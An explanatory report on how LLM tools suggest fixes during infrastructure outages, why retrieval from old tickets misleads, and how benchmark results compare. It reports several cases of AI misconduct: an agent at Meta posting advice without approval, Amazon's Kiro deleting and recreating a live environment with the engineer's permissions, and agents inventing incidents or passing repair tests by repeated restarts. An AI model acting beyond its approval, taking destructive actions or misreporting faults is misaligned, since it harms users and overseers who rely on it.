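# AI troubleshooting suggestions in critical infrastructure and the risk that inexperienced operators follow a wrong one

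## How an outage is handled and where the AI suggestion comes in

Organisations that run power grids, water works, telephone networks and data centres keep operators on duty to respond to incidents, which are unplanned interruptions or degradations of a service that need a response. An operator may be a software engineer on call at home, a technician in a network centre or a dispatcher in a control room. Since about 2023, some operators have had help from large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives a description of the incident, often with records of similar past incidents, and produces a likely diagnosis or a fix. The operator decides whether to act on it.

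A suggestion tool can spare an operator a long search through old records, but its suggestions can be wrong. An operator who is new to the job, or to the system that has failed, may have little to check a suggestion against, and in essential services a wrong action can affect many people.

### From the first alarm to the review

Most incidents are detected through an alarm, which a monitor raises when a measurement such as response time, water pressure or line voltage crosses a threshold. If no alarm goes off, a customer complaint can reveal the problem. One fault can set off many alarms, so in triage someone groups the related ones, judges the incident's severity and assigns it an owner. Diagnosis is the search for what went wrong. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in running online services, splits diagnosis into two parts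 because a ranked list of suspect components does not yet explain the failure.

Mitigation is any action that stops the harm to users, whether or not the cause is known. Repair removes the root cause, the fault whose removal keeps the incident from recurring. The review afterwards should produce something useful for the next shift, such as a corrected procedure or a new alarm.

Operators keep track of outages in tickets and runbooks. A ticket is the written record of one incident, including its symptoms, the steps people took and the stated resolution. A runbook is a written procedure for diagnosing or fixing a known kind of fault. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe how one software team used both. Eight engineers took week-long turns on call for an online data reporting service. Customers could open a ticket in free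 text, but most tickets came from the monitoring system, which filled in the times, the thresholds and a link to the runbook page for that alarm. Each page held a description of the alarm, steps to follow and an annotated history of earlier tickets. Some pages were much more detailed than others, depending on who had written them and how busy that person was.

D'Antonio and Xie, who work at Amazon Web Services, then added an LLM that looked up the runbook, could query logs and other tools, and posted its assessment as a comment on the ticket. The median delay was 36 seconds. An engineer who took a couple of minutes to reach the ticket would nearly always find a diagnosis there before forming their own.

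### Who does what

*A Holistic View of AI-driven Network Incident Management* (Hamadanian, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) draws on discussions with operators at a large public cloud provider. An incident manager there assigned each incident to one on-call engineer, who investigated and mitigated it, then found and fixed the root cause. The provider had more than 100 networking teams, each with its own tools, documents and incident categories, so an engineer with years at the company could still be a beginner in the part of the network that had failed.

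Telecom operations centres usually divide the work among more people. A technician on shift watches the alarms, opens the ticket and tries the documented steps. If those fail, the technician escalates the incident to someone with more expertise or authority, and a field engineer may have to drive to the site for the repair.

NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from a US national energy laboratory, lists the sequence in a power control room as monitoring, alarms, contingency, similar case, study or simulation, redispatch, operating instructions and control. That means the operator sees that a line or generator has dropped out, thinks of a similar past situation, tests a response on a model of the grid, changes how much each power station produces and instructs the people who do the switching. Crews repair the equipment later. A water control room works in a similar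 way. The shift operator watches tank levels and pressures on a screen, switches pumps and valves remotely and calls out maintenance staff for hands-on work.

For the "similar case" step, the slides cite the psychologist Gary Klein's model of rapid decisions, in which experienced people recognise a situation as a familiar type and act on the first workable response without comparing options. Newcomers have few past cases to draw on. A tool that searches past incidents supplies the cases they lack, so it appeals most to the people least able to judge whether a match is good.

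### Why mitigation comes before the cause

Finding the cause of an outage can take hours or days, and users want their service back sooner. Operators therefore track time to mitigation, the time until an incident stops affecting users. Hamadanian and colleagues report that cloud providers treat it as the main indicator of efficiency and try to keep it within 30 minutes. The measurement may start when the fault begins or when someone detects it, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which.

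Reported outage times also depend on when the measurement ends. D'Antonio and Xie measured mean time to *resolve*, which runs until the ticket closes, and their weekly averages for alarm tickets ranged from under one day to almost thirteen. Krafton, a video game publisher, reports a mean time to *repair* of about ten minutes. Both measures are abbreviated MTTR, but they are not directly comparable.

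Zhao and colleagues give an example of a mitigation that doesn't fix the underlying fault. A new release of a payment service has a fault that makes it use more and more memory. The service slows down, the checkout system retries its slow calls, and the extra traffic makes everything even slower. Restarting the service clears the memory and helps for a while, but the fault is still there. Rolling back to the previous release removes it.

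Hamadanian and colleagues describe an outage in Amazon's Tokyo network. Several network devices began to drop traffic, and operators took them out of service, but the same failure then appeared on other devices. A particular pattern of customer traffic had triggered a defect in a protocol introduced only months earlier, so old tickets could not have contained the answer. The operators finally switched the protocol off.

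The operator therefore often has to judge a suggested mitigation before anyone has confirmed the cause. If the symptoms ease, the diagnosis may still be wrong, as the memory example shows. The action may even destroy evidence, since a restart wipes the memory that would have revealed the fault.

### The same mistake in IT and in operational technology

Information technology (IT) stores and processes data. Operational technology (OT) is computer equipment that monitors or controls physical things such as pumps, breakers and valves. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security bodies, mention its use in dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic in their joint 2025 guidance.

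A cloud service typically runs as many interchangeable copies, so an unnecessary restart of one copy causes only a few requests to fail. Zhao and colleagues point out that automated restarts depend on instances being replaceable. Restarting a component that has no spare copy, such as a central database, takes a slow service down completely. Even then, the damage is mostly to data and availability, and engineers can often undo it.

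In a treatment works, water and chemicals keep moving while a controller reboots. Starting a pump against a closed valve can wreck the pump. Putting a power line back into service while a crew is working on it can kill someone. Engineers can't undo a burst main the way they can roll back a bad software release.

The same industry can use both IT and OT. A water company has a billing system, which is IT, and a data centre has cooling plant and backup generators, which are OT. IT faults can also endanger people, since a software fault in a telephone network can cut them off from the emergency services.

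### How much the tool does

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on LLMs in IT operations, interviewed on-call engineers and defined five degrees of automation. The table applies each degree to the payment service with the memory fault.

| Degree | What the tool might produce | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | A list of the systems that depend on the payment service | Diagnosis, choice of fix, execution |
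| Proposing a fix | Advice to roll back the latest release, with reasons | Judging the advice, working out the commands, running them |
| Recommending a command | The team's existing rollback script | Checking that it fits this case, running it |
| Writing a script | New code that rolls back the release and clears the backlog | Reading the code, running it |
| Executing | The rollback itself | Reviewing the result |

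Zhang and colleagues report that only one of these, proposing a fix, existed before LLMs. They found little work on automatic execution and considered its practical value unproven. The papers they reviewed run only to the end of 2024.

Zhao and colleagues instead sort systems by authority, meaning the most a system does without a new human decision. A copilot retrieves and recommends. A read-only investigator chooses its own queries but changes nothing. A supervised operator carries out an action once a person has approved it, and a closed loop carries out pre-approved actions without further approval. On this scale, a tool that writes a forty-line script is still a copilot if a person runs the script. That is correct about authority but can mislead about control, because a person can paste in a finished script without understanding the system, while turning general advice into commands requires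 some understanding of it.

This report covers every arrangement in which a person still acts, including the one where the tool carries out a fix after someone approves it.

### The person as safeguard

This arrangement, in which a person must decide before the AI's proposal takes effect, is usually called human in the loop. Hamadanian and colleagues chose it for their design partly because they assumed the tool would make mistakes. But the safeguard only works if the person's decision adds something to the tool's proposal.

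Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits in the 1990s brought the term into common use and distinguished between two errors.

An operator makes a commission error by following an automated suggestion that is wrong. Suppose a website slows down and the tool proposes restarting the database. A graph on the operator's other screen shows that the cause is an overloaded network link. The operator restarts the database anyway, which takes the site down completely.

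An operator makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated system did not point it out. For example, after a storm, a water operator might read an AI summary of two hundred alarms instead of the alarm list. If the summary leaves out falling pressure at one pumping station, nobody may look at that station until customers lose water.

An operator can make a commission error without automation bias, by checking a suggestion carefully and accepting it because they lack the knowledge to see that it is wrong. This is always possible with inexperienced operators, and it needs a different remedy, because telling people to be more vigilant does not help those who were already vigilant.

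### Where operators use these tools in 2026

Cloud and software operators use AI suggestion tools on live systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on large online systems, identifies four AI operations agents that have reportedly been used in production. One of them, XiHe, assisted in over 3,000 incidents in twelve months and reportedly cut the time to find a root cause by 25.8%. All of these reports come from the operators that built the agents, and nobody has independently replicated the results. D'Antonio and Xie's account covers 232 incidents over 17 weeks and has no control group.

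Most of these systems leave it to people to act. Zhao and colleagues classified 22 LLM-based systems by what each did in its evaluation. Fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators, and two could change a running system within tight limits. The 22 include research prototypes, so these counts reflect what researchers have built and tested more than what companies have bought.

TechTarget's *Datadog shops* describes a similar approach at the games publisher Krafton. At a June 2026 conference held by the monitoring company Datadog, a Krafton engineer said his company uses AI to help responders, not replace them, because it still makes wrong judgments during incidents and some actions are hard to reverse. Getswish, which runs Sweden's Swish payment app and is much closer to critical infrastructure, planned to evaluate some of Datadog's agents but had not decided which would be relevant.

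Electric utilities use plenty of AI, but most of it does jobs like spotting a failing transformer in sensor data, rather than reading old tickets and telling a dispatcher what to do next. T&D World's *Deloitte* covers an April 2026 survey of executives at 60 US utilities, in which equipment inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management were among the most mature uses. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* mentions AI that monitors transmission lines and isolates faults. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, LLMs typically run in a utility's business networks, while predictive models run nearer the equipment.

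The best-documented LLM trial in grid operations is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid. The tool, Genie, comes from the software company OATI. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* says it can make recommendations to operators in real time. "Outage management" in this pilot concerns requests for planned maintenance, not advice to operators during a blackout, as Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain in CAISO's own account, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. In 2026 OATI convened a panel on field experience with CAISO and other organisations. Its write-up, *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, acknowledges that one wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage.

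Publicly documented AI tools for advising operators during a grid emergency are still at the research stage. *eGridGPT* (2024) presented a concept for an LLM control-room assistant. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services will develop such tools and test them on scenarios in the laboratory's operations centre. The US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July 2026, and according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, several of them concern grid operations.

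None of these accounts covers a water utility's control room or a telephone company's operations centre. Operators may well be using AI more than the published accounts show, since they can paste an alarm into a general chatbot without any pilot project, and utilities would not necessarily know. An expert cited in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why.

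## How a suggestion is made from past tickets, and how it goes wrong

Most tools that base their advice on past incidents follow the same steps. They prepare old tickets and runbooks, convert them into numbers for comparison, and find the ones most like the current incident. They then pass these, along with current system readings, to a language model, which writes the suggestion. An error can enter at any step, and it usually doesn't show in the finished text.

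In this invented example, a water utility monitors 40 pumping stations from one control room. Each station reports its tank levels and pressures through a gateway, a computer that accepts the stations' connections and passes on their readings. One night the readings from six stations stop. A technician three weeks into the job opens a ticket, "telemetry lost, 6 stations", and asks the suggestion tool what to do.

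### Preparing the tickets

Raw tickets are full of pasted alarms, half-finished conversations and duplicates, and some have no resolution, so someone has to decide which ones are worth searching. In *TSG Suggester*, Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system that recommends troubleshooting guides, the company's name for runbooks. They started from more than 30,000 incidents, kept those for which an engineer had recorded a guide, and tested the system on a sample of 314, covering 112 guides from 18 teams. Because every incident in the sample had a guide, the test doesn't measure how the system behaves when none exists.

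Machine logs need a different kind of cleaning, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Log parsing separates the fixed part of a message from the parts that vary, so "Station 14 disconnected at 02:13" becomes "station * disconnected at *", and a thousand such lines shrink to one. In *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which tested a diagnosis tool that runs on a company's own hardware, removing duplicates this way raised accuracy by 15 percentage points.

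An embedding model then turns each text into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so the vector for "no readings from station 14" is close to the one for "telemetry lost at pumping station", although the two texts share few words. A search that matches only words misses such pairs. TriFleetRCA uses this kind of search, so it can't connect "cannot allocate memory" with "oomkilled", a label for a program that the system has stopped because memory ran out.

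Runbooks are harder to match to a new incident than past tickets are. Pan and colleagues explain that engineers usually describe the fix in a runbook ("restart the ingestion workers"), while incident reports describe the symptom ("customers reporting 503s on sign-in"). A long runbook that covers several faults also gets an unspecific vector that is somewhat close to everything. TSG Suggester therefore splits each runbook by its headings. An LLM writes a short description of the problem each section solves and the conditions that trigger it, and the system embeds that description.

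### Finding and ranking the nearest matches

The tool converts the new incident into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5, which gives 0.96.

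At the water utility, ten old tickets score above 0.9, and technicians closed eight of them with "restart the gateway". The scores are high because the descriptions are alike, but they don't measure whether the causes are alike.

The first search is fast and rough, so many tools re-rank the best matches using further evidence. TSG Suggester combines two kinds in one score:

score(incident, guide) = α × (highest cosine similarity with any section) + (1 − α) × (overlap in named items)

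The named items are service names, error codes and diagnostic tools, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The second term helps distinguish guides that have almost the same wording but mention different error codes, but only if the code appears in the incident description.

*KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnosis system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that also takes the age of past incidents into account. When KRCA searches earlier failures of a service, it scores each one by giving a weight of 0.5 to matching service names, 0.2 to matching names of abnormal measurements and 0.3 to a term that shrinks exponentially with the incident's age.

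TSG Suggester's top suggestion was the guide that the engineer had used for 54.78% of incidents, and that guide was among its top five suggestions for 82.48%. The figures for plain text search were 46.20% and 81.20%, so TSG Suggester mostly improved the top suggestion. When Pan and colleagues added machine-written captions of the guides' screenshots to plain text search, the top-five figure fell by 22.64 points, because a caption like "a screenshot of a monitoring dashboard" fits a large share of the guides.

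Pan and colleagues recommend showing five guides instead of one because, they argue, an engineer can dismiss four wrong ones in seconds. That may be true for someone who knows the system, but they measured how well the guides were ranked and not how engineers used them.

### Adding live readings and writing the fix

Old tickets describe past incidents, so the better tools also collect data on the current one. Zhang and colleagues divide this data into metrics (measurements such as memory use), logs (records of events) and traces (the path of one request through the system). *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG, and the MCP* (Papapanagiotou, 2025) describes a system at Amazon that combines embedding search over incidents, dashboards and playbooks with live logs, configurations and tickets.

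There is usually far too much of this data to give to a model. Kuaishou runs more than 200,000 small services, often with over 400 measurements each. KRCA starts at the alarm and follows the calls from one service to the next, keeping only those whose errors or delays correlate with the alarm. It passes three suspected services to a group of LLM agents, which are programs in which a model chooses its own queries and works through the results. If the filter drops the service that caused the fault, the agents may never examine it.

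In the last step, the model receives the incident, the retrieved records and the live data as one long text. It continues this text word by word, drawing each word from those that are probable given everything before it. If most of the retrieved records end in a restart, "restart" becomes a very probable continuation.

Retrieval supplies facts that the model lacks. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025), a paper on responding to cyberattacks, gives the example of a model trained on data up to 2020 that is used on a vulnerability discovered in 2021. From the logs alone, the model produces the generic advice "isolate host". With a retrieved description of the vulnerability, it produces specific countermeasures.

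The method also has the model generate several candidate actions, predict the outcome of each, and keep the one with the shortest predicted recovery time. This can filter out some bad actions, but it can't make up for a fact missing from the input, because the model generates every candidate and every prediction without it.

### What the restart does

In the invented example, the tool answers: "Restart the gateway. Eight of ten similar incidents were resolved this way." The second sentence is true.

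A year earlier, the utility had replaced the old gateway with one that identifies itself to the stations using a certificate, a digital credential with an expiry date. The certificate expired at midnight. The stations check it only when they open a connection, so the expiry did not affect those already connected. Six stations briefly lost their mobile signal after midnight and rejected the expired certificate when they tried to reconnect.

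The technician restarts the gateway. That closes the other 34 connections, and now none of the 40 stations can reconnect. The pumps keep running under their local controllers, but nobody in the control room can see a tank level or change a setting.

One line in the gateway's connection log would have been enough to distinguish the two causes. In the old incidents, the gateway software had frozen, and the log showed connection attempts timing out. Tonight it shows "certificate has expired". Installing a new certificate could have brought the six stations back, but the tool had no access to that log and the technician's ticket didn't quote it.

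### Why similar tickets mislead

The example combines several weaknesses, and each can occur alone. The most basic is that the same symptom can have different causes. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), agents that searched raw incident histories solved fewer problems than agents with no memory, partly because incidents with similar symptoms ranked above incidents with the same root cause. Jiang and colleagues tested KRCA on 300 real failures. It named the right service in 88% of them with its weighted memory, 81% with no memory and 78% with a plain similarity search. Neither result supports the assumption that any history is better than none, though the gap between 81% and 78% is only nine failures, so the harm in the second study is uncertain.

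A runbook can be out of date without appearing to be. Hammar and colleagues note that response playbooks are hard to keep in line with changing threats and systems, and at Amazon an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Duplicate guides make this worse. Pan and colleagues say that teams write guides without reading each other's, so an engineer who finds one of two near-identical guides can't know that a more current one exists. Giving newer records more weight helps a little (KRCA's score fell from 88% to 85% without its age term), but a ticket from last week may quote a procedure from five years ago.

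Sometimes a procedure was right when it was written, but the equipment has since changed. The pumping-station tickets, for example, correctly described the old gateway. Pumps and controllers change less often than software, but a single replacement can make years of tickets wrong at once, and nothing in the tickets shows that the equipment has changed.

Some tickets also record a workaround or a guess. Operators often close a ticket once the alarm has cleared, and restarts clear many alarms. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an older test for AI operations agents, a loop that kept restarting components could pass 8 of 18 repair tasks without fixing the fault. In a ticket archive, every such restart would count as a success unless someone later corrected the record. Several tickets may also agree only because operators copied the same early guess.

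A search for the nearest past ticket always returns one, even when none is relevant. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on self-driving haulage trucks, says one reason not to rely on past tickets for trucks is that their failures are too varied and rare, whereas cloud companies have thousands of similar outages. Serious failures at a water or power utility are probably more like truck failures. A tool can refuse to answer when the similarity score is too low, but that wouldn't have helped the technician, whose matches all scored above 0.9.

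### Mistaking a companion for the cause

During an outage, many readings become abnormal at once, and most are effects of the fault or coincidences. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examines a banking system with 136 deliberately introduced faults. Monitoring flagged two components as slow in 97–98% of fault-free periods, yet they were the root cause in only 7–14% of incidents. The actual root cause had the highest anomaly score in only 8% of incidents. An experienced operator would probably know that those two components always look slow. A newcomer wouldn't know this, and a model given only data from the half hour around the incident would have no record of it.

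A model can also make this error by blaming the component that reported the problem. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a catalogue of reasoning failures in LLM diagnosis, gives the example of a web service that logs "an error occurred in a downstream service". The model names the web service as the root cause, although the message places the error downstream.

In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates LLMs as superhuman at reading logs but says they still struggle to separate causation from correlation. According to a summary on daily.dev, his examples included a broken cache that Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed as a shortage of capacity. The two are easy to confuse because a system that has lost its stored results has to compute them again, which makes it look overloaded.

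A small test by Jiang and colleagues on 20 incidents suggests that the problem grows with the amount of data. When only a few measurements were abnormal, an LLM always included the causal one among its top three. When more were abnormal, its accuracy fell to about 30%. Expert rules about which kinds of measurement can affect which others kept accuracy above 60%.

Agents also tend to stop looking too early. Clark and colleagues found that every agent they tested treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause of the failure. In one task, they set an invalid password on a database. The agents often attributed the crash to a low memory limit, even though a basic network check succeeded and the database login failed, which pointed to the password. In one run, the agent listed the password command several times in its notes as a possible cause but still concluded that memory was the problem.

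### Finding a fault where there is none

The AI may also invent a cause. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested four AI agents on a demonstration web shop with 24 small services. They asked each agent three questions while nothing was wrong. Codex with a small GPT model and HolmesGPT with Claude Sonnet each reported an incident in two of the three cases. The other two agents reported no incidents.

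In one run, Codex traced some leftover error messages to a component that had restarted 74 minutes earlier and presented this as the cause. In another, HolmesGPT's connection test failed because a program was missing from its own working directory, but HolmesGPT reported that the checkout service was down and described effects on several other services. A third answer attributed the supposed incident to certificate errors that were real but unrelated to the checkout. A certificate error therefore isn't proof by itself, but it settles the pumping-station case because it comes from the connections that failed.

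The study needs careful reading because Causely's own staff wrote it and the company sells the product it tested, which gives agents a map of a system's causes and dependencies. With that product, false incidents disappeared for HolmesGPT and fell to one in three for Codex. Each agent answered each question only once per condition, so "67%" means two answers out of three. Two of the three questions also began by asserting that the checkout service had a high error rate, so a correct answer had to contradict the person asking. However, an operator who turns to a tool because of a false alarm will word the question in much the same way.

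Sparse reports also make models more likely to invent causes. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested LLMs on written incident reports and found that they filled gaps with plausible causes. In one case, file uploads had failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model correctly identified file uploads as the affected function but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue. An inexperienced operator given that answer might well restart the database.

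### How often current systems are right

SREGym is one of the more demanding public tests. In each of its 90 problems, Clark and colleagues run real cloud software, introduce a fault and let an agent investigate and repair it. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which another LLM grades against nine yes-or-no questions. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, that grader agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. The agent then attempts a repair, and the test checks whether the fault is gone and the system works again.

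Across four combinations of agent and model, with and without background disturbances, 38–73% of diagnoses were right, 40–79% of repairs worked, and both succeeded in 27–61% of runs. The disturbances were minor and cleared up by themselves, but they lowered every combination's diagnosis score. Claude Code, the best at diagnosis, fell from 72.6% to 62.6%.

Unfamiliar faults made a much larger difference. On problems carried over from older tests, the three stronger combinations got both diagnosis and repair right in 58–64% of runs without disturbances. On 13 new problems, which include hardware faults and faults that feed on each other, they did so in 15–28%. One of the new problems was a failing disk. The agents attributed its errors to the application software or to dropped connections, and none suggested checking the disk.

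Repairs succeeded in 68–89% of cases after a correct diagnosis, and still succeeded in 22–62% after a wrong one. Some agents matched a symptom to a standard action that happened to work, and others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. Without disturbances, the agent with the best repair record averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

Trial and error of this kind is tolerable on a test system, but an operator who tries four fixes in a row on live pumps is taking a different sort of risk. The repair rates after a wrong diagnosis therefore probably overstate what a suggestion tool would achieve in a control room. If the operator records the wrong cause in the ticket because the fix worked, the next search will return that wrong cause.

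Kuaishou reports higher figures from live operation, where KRCA identified both the responsible service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents over six months. KRCA's misses occurred mainly when services lacked important measurements, which made the search stop too early, or when several services failed at once, which hid the path of the fault. The pumping-station case resembles the first kind of miss, because the tool never received the decisive log line.

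These are company data, and there is reason to be wary of them. In the controlled test of 300 failures, KRCA got the failure type right in 79%, so it can't have got both the service and the type right in more than that. Yet in live operation it got both right in 82%. The live incidents may have been easier, but the engineers who established the true cause would normally have seen KRCA's report first, which could have made them more likely to agree with it.

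The more recent TriFleetRCA reports an accuracy of 0.85–0.95 over 100 analyses, depending on how widely the tool searched. Reassuringly, when the test supplied a falsified runbook, the model didn't follow it in any trial. But all the faults were artificial and occurred on one group of machines.

| Test | Cases | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 314 real incidents | The guide that the engineer had used is in first place | 55% |
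| Clark and colleagues | 90 introduced faults | Diagnosis passes the checklist and the system recovers | 27–61% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 483 real incidents | Service and failure type agree with the engineers' later analysis | 82% |
| *TriFleetRCA* | 100 analyses of introduced faults | The answer contains an expected phrase | 85–95% |
| Dalal and colleagues | One introduced fault, six questions per agent | The answer meets a rubric set in advance | 83–100% without the product |

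The results in the last column don't rank the systems, because they come from different tasks. Choosing among 112 guides is different from sorting failures into a few known types, and both are easier to mark than a free-text explanation. The marking also has flaws. TSG Suggester is marked wrong whenever it finds a better guide than the engineer did, and TriFleetRCA's automatic marking can fail to recognise a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly.

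CloudIR-Bench shows that scoring an answer by how much wording it shares with the reference answer can reward a wrong cause. A typical answer has the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The model can copy A from the report and get most of the marks even if B is wrong. The load-balancer answer scored well this way.

The mix of cases matters at least as much. SREGym deliberately includes rare and awkward faults, whereas live incidents include many routine ones, so a tool could do well over six months at a company and still fail when something new breaks. All five tests also come from cloud computing, so a utility can't use them to find out how often a tool would be wrong about its own pumps or breakers.

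## Documented cases of operators following wrong AI advice

In March 2026 the press reported two cases in which someone acted on a wrong answer from an AI tool, one at Amazon's retail business and one at Meta. The tests in the previous section don't cover this step, because they end when the tool has answered or tried a repair. News reports often mention the two cases together with a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, but in that case the AI tool reportedly made the change itself.

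All three cases became public because journalists saw internal documents or spoke to employees. Both companies confirm that incidents occurred but dispute how the press assigned blame.

### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

In early March, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents within a week. During one, on 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026). More than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector (Rogelberg, *‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026).

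The following Tuesday, Amazon's retail technology teams reviewed the outages at their weekly meeting. Amazon says that only one of them involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says it has fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance. Its statement leaves out what the engineer asked, what the tool recommended, what the engineer did, which service was affected and for how long.

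Roytburg's article never connects the wiki advice to the six-hour outage, although its headline suggests that the advice caused it. According to Rogelberg, Amazon attributed the outage to a software deployment, and Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Wrong advice can lead an engineer to deploy something harmful, so a link is possible, but these accounts don't establish one.

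The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that a briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg relays that the newspaper saw two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. She also cites internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site.

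Amazon replies that there was one incident with an AI tool and no trend, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first claims. The deleted sentence doesn't settle the matter, since someone may have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

### The dispute over senior sign-off

The Financial Times also reported a new rule. According to Rogelberg's summary, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the rule as already in force and notes that Amazon had always reviewed code but had never required separate approval for AI output.

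Amazon denies the report that engineers working with AI tools face new approval requirements. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

A later NDTV report, citing documents seen by Business Insider, complicates the denial. It describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on those systems must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that longer-term safeguards will follow the temporary reset.

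If that report is right, Amazon may have tightened approvals for everyone who changes a critical system but made no rule about AI in particular, and its denial would be literally true. That doesn't explain the reported words about junior and mid-level engineers. Treadwell may have announced a plan that Amazon then dropped, or the newspaper may have misread his email, but the published excerpts are too short to tell.

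The reported rule would in any case be an odd fit for the one incident that Amazon admits. The Decoder describes it as a rule about code changes. An engineer who follows bad advice might instead type a command or alter a setting, and might never submit any code for a colleague to approve. (Whether sign-off catches errors at all is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

### Meta, March 2026

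The Information, a technology news site, first reported the Meta case from internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, a Meta employee acted on an AI agent's answer to their question, which contained inaccurate information. This led to some engineers gaining access to systems they had no permission to see, which held sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", the second-highest level on its scale.

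*Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* (Landymore) says the exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted more than two. A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports the company's assurance that the data stayed inside Meta. A source told The Information there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. ITPro mentions a security review afterwards, but none of these accounts describes what Meta changed as a result.

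Meta's fullest reply came from a spokesperson named Clayton in a report by The Verge, which Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) reproduces in part. Clayton said that the agent changed nothing itself and only posted wrong technical advice, which a human could also have done. The post carried a footer identifying it as automated, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew they were dealing with a bot. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks".

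The Verge's reporter added that a human might have tested the advice before sharing it. Because the answer was posted without approval, the engineer who ran the agent didn't see it first and missed a chance to notice the mistake. It isn't clear whether they would have noticed it, or whether they meant to post the answer anyway.

The agent's post exposed nothing by itself, although most headlines were about the "rogue" agent. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the reported sequence of events supports his claim. A tool that only gives advice ranks lowest on the scale of authority that Zhao and colleagues use, so a company may well regard it as safe. But the damage from its advice depends on what the person following it has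 permission to change.

The case also shows the limits of a warning label, which identifies the source of an answer but doesn't help the reader judge whether it is correct. If Clayton's account is right, the employee knew the answer came from a machine and acted on it anyway.

### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, failed in mid-December 2025 in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the software set-up in which the service runs. The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours.

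According to the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required for such changes.

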